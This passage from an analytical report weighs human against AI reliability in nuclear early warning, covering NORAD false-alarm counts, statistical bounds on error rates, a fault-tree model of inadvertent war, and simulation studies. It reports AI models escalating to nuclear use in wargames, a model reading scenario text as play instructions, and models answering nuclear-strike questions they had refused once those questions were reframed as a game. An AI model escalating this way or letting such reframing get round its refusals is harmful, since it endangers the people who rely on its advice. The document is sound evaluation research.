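The log omits false warnings that computers and communications equipment produced on their own, which an evaluator would especially want to count. All 3,703 routine conferences arose from something a sensor had picked up or from a change to the sensors, and nobody kept records of the equipment's false warnings before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that such warnings might occur two or three times a year. One came on 28 May 1980, from the component that failed again a week later. It lasted six seconds, according to the Department of Defense, and the public did not know of it until the National Security Archive published a declassified memo.

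Sources disagree even on the number of the most serious conferences. GAO lists five threat assessment conferences, including one for the alarm of 6 June 1980. But the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that same day, reports that officers kept the response below that level.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives yearly counts for 1977 to 1983 that support the memo. There were between 43 and 255 possibly threatening display conferences a year, and 999 in all. There were two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. A fifth threat assessment conference in the 18 months that the senators studied would have brought the 1980 count to three rather than two.

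The growth in display conferences does not show that the warning system was getting worse. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by an American naval officer, gives three reasons for the growth: new and more sensitive sensors needed calibration, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the rules for when to hold a conference. A rule change like that can double a count without any increase in mistakes. NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s, so there are no later public counts to settle the matter.

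### From a clean record to an error rate

None of these conferences ended in a launch. That does not make the error rate zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. Suppose that each of *n* independent occasions carries the same chance *p* of a failure. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If *p* were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

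*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, the limit is about 3/*n*, because taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small.

The answer depends heavily on what the analyst counts as an occasion, or in other words on the exposure.

| Exposure without a launch | *n* | 95% upper limit per occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 3,703 | 0.08% |
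| Display conferences on possible threats, 1977–83 | 999 | 0.3% |
| Display conferences on possible threats, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |
| Threat assessment conferences, 1977–83 | 6 | 39% |
| Threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 4 | 53% |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | No limit |

With GAO's count of five threat assessment conferences in the 18 months, the limit would be 45% instead of 53%.

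The data support a human failure rate below 0.1% in the routine conferences but do not exclude a rate of 50% in the four threat assessment conferences. Someone praising the human record and someone arguing for replacing the humans can therefore both cite accurate figures, but for different people. Duty officers handled the routine conferences, and on most of those days there was nothing to get wrong. Senior officers handled the threat assessment conferences. The bottom row is empty, so there is no human baseline for an AI system that would take over a president's decision.

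A large *n* is also less reassuring than it looks, because counting smaller and more numerous occasions lowers the upper limit on the failure rate per occasion but not the limit per year. The 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months come to about 2,470 a year, so a failure rate of 0.08% would mean about two launches a year. The 147 possible threats come to 98 a year, and 2% of 98 is again about two. The yearly limit is the same in both cases because 18 months without a launch can only rule out rates above about two a year. A longer record would lower it. Barrett and colleagues apply the formula to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, assuming that the systems and procedures stayed much the same, and get an upper limit of 8% a year. They acknowledge that many readers will find even that too high to be a useful test.

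The formula also assumes that the occasions were independent, but they were not. The same chip caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, and thousands of conferences involved the same software and many of the same officers. If the 3,703 routine conferences were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the upper limit would be 3%.

A more serious problem is that none of the conferences took place in a nuclear crisis, when the warning system would have followed different rules, so the peacetime record is weak evidence of how crews would perform under those rules. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and needed only two of the three to reach a high-confidence judgement. In a crisis the intelligence would already be pointing to an attack, so one false sensor reading could supply the second source. NORAD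 also feared sabotage, and in a crisis it would have counted an unexplained sensor breakdown as a sign of attack.

The count of zero failures comes from defining failure as a launch. If failure instead means alerting senior officers to something harmless, the rate is 2.7%, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 7%, assuming that all four threat assessment conferences began as one of the 147 possible threats. A rate like this is more useful for comparing people with software because both can be measured against it in a reasonable time. It still needs careful interpretation, since the conference of 3 June 1980 was partly a way to end the alarm.

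None of this covers missed attacks. A government could fill part of this gap by using foreign missile tests to calculate how often its sensors, or an AI system reading their data, overlook a launch. Marsh notes that NORAD used real Soviet test launches to check its system, even when intelligence had announced them in advance.

### Three million trials

The same arithmetic determines how much testing an AI system needs. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million occasions, a developer needs about three million representative trials without a failure. Collecting them in service would take far too long. At the rate seen in 1979 and 1980, three million possible threats would take about 30,000 years to occur, and three million routine conferences about 1,200 years.

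One failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If the developer repairs the fault, the earlier trials no longer count in full, because they tested a different program. The same is true each time a machine-learning system is retrained.

A simulator could run three million alarms in a short time, but it is hard to know whether they are representative, because a simulator contains only the situations its builders thought of. For example, the engineers who built the Thule radar in Greenland could have tested its computer against a million simulated missiles without testing how it would respond to the Moon.

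Software engineers worked through this problem in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of airliners. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could never confirm the reliability that aviation demanded, around one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even testing a thousand copies at once would take 114 years, which is too long for certifying an aircraft.

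Engineers had hoped to get around this by having separate teams write versions of a program that would then vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that engineers can't assume independence, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and that demonstrating it would take about as much testing as demonstrating the reliability directly. Their objection also applies to a warning chain in which one AI model checks another, particularly if both were trained on similar data.

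Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect if that person began with no knowledge of the failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of getting through the next year. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the quality of the design or experience with similar systems.

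Mathematical proof is one alternative, because it can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input without any trials. A developer can prove that software never drops a message or never sounds the alarm without signals from two sensors. But proving that it never mistakes sunlight for a missile would first require a complete mathematical description of how both look to a satellite.

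People cannot pass the million-trial test either. No warning officer has faced three million alarms, and the record of senior officers is consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. An evaluator who demands a proven one-in-a-million rate from software but accepts people on trust has decided in favor of people before making the comparison. It is just as easy to bias the comparison toward software, by comparing its millions of simulated successes with a crew's few dozen real alarms.

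Less ambitious claims require far fewer tests. Suppose operators wrongly pass on 5% of false alarms. If a system handles 59 representative false alarms without an error, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. A government can therefore use testing to find out whether software is better than a mediocre operator at a common task, but not to establish that either is safe enough for the rarest and worst cases.

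### Records of the staff

Armed forces also keep records on staff reliability. The US Personnel Reliability Program screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons and removes those whom commanders or doctors judge unfit. The physician Herbert Abrams reported in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991) that the programme covered more than 100,000 people for much of the 1970s and 1980s and removed roughly 3% to 5% of them in most years. The reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, mental illness and trouble with the law.

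That percentage is the share of people who lost their certification, not an error rate, and most of them had probably never mishandled a weapon or a warning. A rise in removals might mean that more people were unfit or that commanders had become stricter. The figure also excludes everyone whose problem went unnoticed. Still, Abrams's data show that the "typical operator" is not always the rested, sober specialist people tend to picture when they compare a person with a machine.

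The removals are also relevant to the rule that two people must act together. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of the staff are unfit at any one time. If each person's fitness were independent of their partner's, both would be unfit in about one pairing in 600. But people who work together may drink together or cover for each other, which would make such pairings more common.

Misconduct can spread widely through a unit, as it did at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that missile launch officers there had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency test. Investigators had discovered the cheating while looking into drug use. The case eventually implicated around 90 officers, close to half of the base's launch crews. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed that anything short of a perfect score would hurt their careers.

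An evaluator who had used those scores as a human baseline would have credited the crews with near-perfect knowledge. Their true level is unknown, though many of the officers could probably have passed honestly, since they were cheating to turn a good score into a perfect one. AI developers face a similar problem when test questions leak into a model's training data. The remedy in both cases is a test that nobody has seen before.

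Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have tried to measure error by task instead of by person. The standard tables of error probabilities are in Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst splits a job into steps, looks up the probability for each one and adjusts it for stress and for how much colleagues depend on each other.

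Two of the handbook's methods are relevant to warning crews. One estimates how likely a control-room team is to have failed to diagnose an abnormal event as time passes:

| Time since the alarm | Chance that the team has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |

If something similar holds for missile warning, a crew with three minutes to make a first judgement is working under the conditions in which people are least reliable. A tool that gave the crew ten more minutes might then do more good than one that made the judgement for them.

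The other method deals with checkers who are not independent. If a checker working alone would miss an error with probability *N*, the handbook puts the probability at (1 + *N*)/2 when the checker depends heavily on the first person. Someone who would miss 1% of errors alone then misses 50.5%. This is almost the same as the pass rate assumed for the deferential checkers in the earlier worked example, so that assumption is consistent with ordinary practice in reactor safety.

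The tables are least reliable for the kind of decision that matters most in nuclear warning. Serious reactor emergencies were too rare to supply data, so much of the tables' content is expert judgement, to which Swain and Guttmann attached wide uncertainty ranges. For complex tasks under extreme stress they suggest an error rate of about 25%, which is more a rough indication that people become unreliable than a measurement. Reactor operators also assume that an alarm means something is wrong, whereas warning officers know that every alarm so far has been false. The handbook's figures describe people who are slow to find a real fault, but the danger in the near misses was that someone would believe a false alarm.

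### A model of inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues went further than anyone else in turning the alarm counts into a probability of war. They modelled inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They assumed that Russian warning procedures work much like the American ones, because too little is public about the Russian procedures to model them separately.

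The model is a fault tree, which uses much the same arithmetic as the event trees that Saltini and Pan propose but starts with the disaster and works back to the events that could produce it. For each kind of false alarm,

launches per year = alarms per year × P(alarm reaches the leader) × P(leader launches)

and the total is the sum over all kinds of alarm. At a total rate of *x* launches a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−*x*).

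In calm times an alarm has to pass through a threat assessment conference to reach the leader. In a crisis the model adds a shortcut, in which a mere display conference can reach the leader if officers have not resolved it before time runs out. If they take *y* minutes on average and the leader must decide within *w* minutes, then

P(still unresolved) = e^(−*w*/*y*)

The model's most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) lists the decision times, which mostly come from a model of the 1980s. In a crisis, a Russian leader who sees apparent intercontinental missiles has about 16 minutes to decide, and the formula gives 1% of alarms still unresolved after that time. An American leader who sees apparent missiles from a submarine has just over three minutes, which leaves 40% unresolved. A Russian leader facing a submarine close to the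 coast has effectively no time, so nearly every alarm of this kind would be unresolved.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis, counted as one in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The same crisis |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 43–255 a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
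| Time to resolve an alarm | 1–6 minutes on average | Earlier models |
| Leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | Average of 1 in 3 | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Leader launches on a false alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, equally likely | No cases |

The last two rows come from a formula for events that have never happened. If a failure could have occurred on *n* occasions and never did, the model treats its probability *p* as uncertain, with density

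*f*(*p*) = (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*

The average of this distribution is 1/(*n* + 2), which is a third with one case and a half with none. With so little evidence, these figures come mostly from the formula and contain almost no information about leaders. The single case is also doubtful, because sceptics question whether Yeltsin ever seriously considered a launch in 1995. Removing it would raise the figure for calm times from a third to a half, so the estimated danger would increase because a piece of evidence had turned out to be weak.

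The computer drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges. In the main version, where leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, the average chance of inadvertent war was 2% a year and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. In the other version, where leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the average was 1%, the median was 0.3%, and the range was wider.

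Multiplying two of the model's averages roughly reproduces its crisis-only figure of 1%. The average chance of a crisis is 2.7% a year, and the average chance that a leader would launch in one is 50%, which gives 1.3%. This calculation assumes that a crisis would almost always bring at least one alarm to a leader, which is plausible given the display conference counts and the very short decision times. The detailed alarm data therefore make little difference to the result, which depends mostly on how often crises occur, for which the model has one clear example, and on how leaders behave in them, for which it has none.

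When Barrett and colleagues tested what would happen if false alarms became rarer, the risk fell by less than the number of alarms did. Fewer threat assessment conferences mean a smaller *n*, so the formula gives a higher probability that the next one will reach a leader. If software halved the number of false alarms, the modelled risk would fall by less than half, partly because the people left in the chain would have a shorter record of correct decisions.

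Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to specific values. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time. If both took their forces off alert for half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. Neither measure requires better people or machines, so a fair assessment of AI in the warning chain would compare it with changes like these as well as with the present crews.

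Earlier analysts drew very different conclusions from the same NORAD figures. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) considered launch on warning, in which leaders fire before any warhead has landed, and found that a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. Marsh had already criticised related work by Sennott and Crissey for counting display conferences as false alarms, which NORAD did not do, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if nobody resolved an alarm in time. In a thesis, Marsh found accidental war improbable as long as leaders waited for two kinds of sensor to agree, and significantly more likely under launch on warning. Much of this disagreement is about whether the people in the chain count as a safeguard. Barrett and colleagues include them but have to guess how reliable they are.

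Another way to check the model is to compare it with an independent estimate. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long argued for applying reactor-style risk analysis to deterrence, put the chance of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year. That is close to the median of Barrett and colleagues, but they estimated only one of those causes, and the two studies share some of Hellman's assumptions about crises. Hellman concedes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that carrying the method over from engineering poses significant challenges. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. In 2018, Baum and colleagues, who included two of the three people behind the 2013 model, built a broader one but left out the probabilities because supplying them would have taken "considerable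 guesswork".

The fault tree still helps identify where an AI system could make a difference. Suppose software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, from 3.5 minutes to 1.75. By the model's formula, the share of alarms still unresolved when an American leader had to respond to an apparent submarine attack would fall from 40% to 16%. For a Russian leader with 16 minutes to respond, it would fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Faster resolution would make no difference for a Russian leader with no time to respond. The benefit could disappear if leaders were more willing to launch on an alarm that software had classified as real, and neither the conference counts nor the staff records contain evidence on whether they would be.

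## Experiments with people and AI models in crisis decisions

No leader has ever faced a missile attack conference, so the alarm records don't show how one would behave in it. Researchers can partly fill this gap with simulated crises, which they can repeat as often as they like with both people and AI models. They can also test how readily people follow a machine's advice, which affects whether software that resolves alarms faster would make anyone safer.

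### Nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known experiment and published it in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

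On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, so neither could react until the next turn. Of the 30 possible actions, eight were concessions, up to complete surrender; one was a return to the starting positions; 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure; and ten involved nuclear weapons. Payne ranked the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

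The 95% figure means that in 20 of the 21 games at least one side reached level 450, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level, counting a game against itself twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
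|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

"Nuclear use" is a slightly misleading label for actions at 450 or above, because two of them are threats. In one, a country aims at the enemy's major cities and demands surrender. In the other, it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. A model that jumped straight to either would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing any. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those occurred in three separate games and no nuclear weapons were fired later in them, the share of games with nuclear use would fall to 17 in 21, or 81%.

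Accidents also raised the count. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher, so moving weapons forward could turn into a strike. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were such accidents, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

The rules rewarded escalation, too. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to how much higher it was, and enough territory won the game. Strategic threats had their full value only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The score counted territory and military forces, with no penalty for civilian deaths. Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario described a coming enemy strike and included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent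 can complete their preparations".

Time limits seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, some much more threatening, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Either way, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was with them.

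No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which they did in about 7% of choices. They avoided concessions partly because, under the rules, a player that conceded lost territory. Human players might have accepted that loss more often, but the experiment didn't include any.

### The missing human players

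Payne's human baseline is the historical record, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne accepts that this record may reflect survivorship bias, and that the taboo against nuclear use might break under enough pressure. The record also covers different situations, because few real leaders, if any, have believed they had a fixed number of moves left before their government was destroyed.

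The press nevertheless reported a comparison between models and people. A *New York Post* headline called the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", and Singer quotes it as accurate. Singer also writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". That figure is a share of games, though the wording suggests a share of decisions.

Nazir and Imtiaz go further in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, writing that Payne's simulation "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo". They contrast the models with Petrov, who in their view did observe it. But Petrov was judging whether an alarm was real, and he had no weapon to fire. To compare people with models, a researcher would have to give a model a doubtful satellite warning like Petrov's, or have people play Payne's game with the same scoring and deadlines.

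It is still plausible that people would be more cautious than the models in Payne's game. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American wargames from 1958 to 1972 in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But those games were discussions run by umpires, with no score that favoured the more violent move, and their rules were too different from those of Payne's game to work out how much more cautious people would be.

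All three models are now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 AI models in November 2026, and the leading ones included GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Even in February, two of Payne's three models were not their makers' strongest, and the version of Claude dated from May 2025. Payne leaves open whether newer versions will behave the same way, so the 95% figure describes these three models in one game.

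### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and AI models the same scenario. They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and formed 48 teams, which acted as advisers to the American president. In the scenario, set in 2026, many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. Each team first recommended when the ships should fire and how they should use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers then announced that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and each team recommended a response.

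GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing and 21 possible actions as the human players, and each model played 80 games in every version of the experiment. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction for both people and models. The conditions matched much better than in most comparisons of people and AI.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The researchers designed the game to have no best answer, so the results cannot show whether the models or the experts would handle a crisis better.

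The human and simulated teams may also differ on some of the actions they appeared to choose "about as often". With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates for an action that about half the teams chose would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant.

The results of this study were mixed, so Payne oversimplifies in summarising it as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the people. On the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon do the targeting, which was riskier. The overall score, aggressive actions minus calming ones, depended on how long a discussion the model had to write before deciding. Longer discussions made all three models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level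 and tended to push GPT-4o past it.

The models were also less likely than the human teams to keep choosing calming actions. Of the human teams that chose calming actions on the first move, 65% chose aggressive ones on the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. Because there were so few human teams, their true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

The human and model conditions differed in one important way, because the experts argued with one another while a single model wrote the whole discussion for an imaginary team. Its characters made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should. Describing all the team members as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. The researchers had also asked the models to imitate people rather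 than to give the best advice they could. A defence ministry that used these simulations as a cheap human baseline would have learned very little about real officers.

The options went no further than conventional strikes and an invasion, so the study did not test nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the American military tried replacing human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" and nuclear use became more common. This agrees with the headlines about Payne's study, but the programs of that period followed rules that people had written.

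### People who take advice from a machine

In most roles governments might give to AI, a person receives the output and decides what to do with it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

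After most answers, a participant received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change the answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. A random draw decided whether the advice was right, so advisers described as fully tested were no more accurate than the others. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

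People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Most of the influences on that rate were small:

- Describing the AI as well tested raised it by about 1.7 percentage points, and the same description of a human analyst raised it by 1.6.
- Harder pictures raised it by 3.5 points when the advice came from an AI and by 4.1 when it came from a person.
- With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most.

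Horowitz and Kahn interpret the last pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The curve is least certain at the top, where there were few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The evidence is less clear on whether people trusted the AI more than the human analyst. They followed the human more often than the AI when the adviser was well tested, and the AI more often when it was not. In one regression, the estimated effect of AI advice is 4.5 points, but the 90,160 observations seem to include the rounds without advice, in which nobody could change an answer. Much of the 4.5 points therefore probably comes from comparing advice with no advice.

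Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, either. Suppose a participant is right with probability *a* and believes the adviser is right with probability *q*. There are only two possible answers, so if the two disagree, one of them must be right. If their errors are independent,

P(adviser is right, given that they disagree) = *q*(1 − *a*) / [*q*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *q*)]

This is more than one half whenever *q* is greater than *a*, so people should follow any adviser they believe to be better than they are. In the practice rounds, participants classified 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an algorithm that had supposedly been tested extensively.

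The most relevant military comparison has the same problem. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In rounds with advice, the cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. The cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as untested, but the description made no significant difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group.

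Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, perhaps because of their training. But the cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. By the rule above, a civilian should follow almost any adviser who is better than chance, tested or not, whereas a cadet should follow only one who is right more than 77% of the time. The difference in skill alone could therefore produce both of the differences the researchers found.

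The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before the cadets' generation had become used to chatbots. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task has not changed, but they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference in results.

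Kahn and colleagues counted actual mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the answer against the picture. The civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of these trials. Applying that figure to a warning crew would be risky. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Nobody has time to develop that sort of trust in a ten-round survey with random advice, but an officer who has watched a system perform well for years might accept its rare mistakes much more often.

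Neither survey tested the opposite failure, in which the person doesn't look because the machine raises no alarm. In a warning chain, that failure would mean missing an attack.

### Games, refusals and repeated runs

People in an experiment know that nobody will die. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade, an incentive quite different from a duty officer's. A game may make people bolder because mistakes harm no one, or more cautious because researchers are watching.

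Models may also respond to the fact that they are in a game. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'". Claude seems to have treated a line meant to describe the situation as a hint about how to play. A president in a real crisis has advisers and intelligence reports, but no instructions from the author of a scenario.

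*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides firmer evidence that the framing matters. It tests whether the language of a prompt affects a model's choice in a nuclear crisis. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine models answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

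Results from games may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a strike to someone who asked it directly. But refusing to answer is different from advising against a strike. In real use, a refusal could leave a commander without advice, and an impatient user could reword the question as a game.

Repeating a simulation adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Suppose that any two runs of the same model have a correlation ρ, because the same training lies behind both. Then *n* runs carry as much information about AI models in general as

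*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, 80 runs would be worth about two. A government that wants to know about one particular model has less of a problem, since the runs are a fair sample of that model's answers to that prompt. Even then, 20 games out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 76%. Human samples need a similar correction. Lamparth's 214 experts count as 48 observations, because members of a team decided together.

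*Humanity's First Exam* shows how consistently a model can repeat its errors. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 86% when the researchers required 16 correct answers in a row, four on each variant in a group.

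The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. It gave at least one correct answer in four tries 97.9% of the time, almost the same as its single-try score. A warning centre that asked the same model again would have caught hardly any of these mistakes.

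A different model may not help much either. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. People differed more from models than the models did from each other. People did best on questions about images and worst on arithmetic and logic, while models did the reverse. A person and a model could therefore make a better pair than two models, as long as the person does not copy the model's answer.

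The study selected its questions in two ways that favoured its human baseline. Four people answered one question from each group, without calculators or other tools, and were right 91% of the time. That figure was 80% before the researchers removed ambiguous questions and those that at least two of the four people got wrong. The researchers had also kept only questions that at least one AI model from earlier in 2026 had failed. The five best models still did better than the people on a single try.

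The people's 91% and the models' 86% are not comparable, because each person answered a question only once. On 63% of the questions, four different people all answered correctly. The study did not test whether one person would get the same question right four times in a row, or whether they could do so at the end of a night shift.

### Standards for a human comparison

Unclear human baselines are also common outside crisis games. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable claims that a model has outperformed people. Their checklist covers how to design the comparison, recruit participants, run the test, analyse the results and report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their review as evidence that evaluators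 often report a model scored "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were.

The STREAM standard asks developers to report the size of the human sample, how they recruited participants, and how they got them to perform at their best. It also asks them to name the exact model version and active safeguards, give the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty, and include results under other conditions. Developers should also say which results, if any, would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability.

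Payne's study meets several of these requirements. Payne gives the model versions, publishes the code and the full list of actions, and explains the scoring, so readers can see that threats count towards the 95%. The study does not state that no people played the game, which would have made the headlines harder to justify. Lamparth and colleagues describe their players' backgrounds and how the human and simulated games differed, so readers can see that the models agreed with the experts under unusual conditions.

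Neither checklist settles whether researchers should test the AI on its own against a human. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers should do more to measure how well people perform with an AI system. They cite research in which a more accurate model made the combined team perform worse because people found its mistakes harder to predict. They would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first check, use simulated people for early work on collaboration, and bring in real participants before an important system goes into use. They also warn that simulated people probably show too little bias, fatigue and emotion, which fits Lamparth's finding that simulated pacifists and sociopaths were indistinguishable.

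Testing real crews with an AI system would be practical for common mistakes, but rare ones would require much larger experiments. If one way of displaying the system's advice led crews to accept 9% of its errors and another led them to accept 18%, researchers would need to plant about 220 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 in each group. Crews who often met planted errors would also start looking for them, and would no longer behave as they would on an ordinary shift. Radiologists similarly flagged more images when half the batch showed cancer.

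## Air defence, military AI and driverless cars in use

Systems in service make errors that nobody planted, and their crews have worked with them for months or years. Nobody caught some of these errors in time, so the record includes disasters as well as rescues. The evidence on air defence comes mainly from official inquiries, that on military AI mostly from anonymous officials, and that on driverless cars from crash reports and mileage.

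### Three mistaken shootdowns

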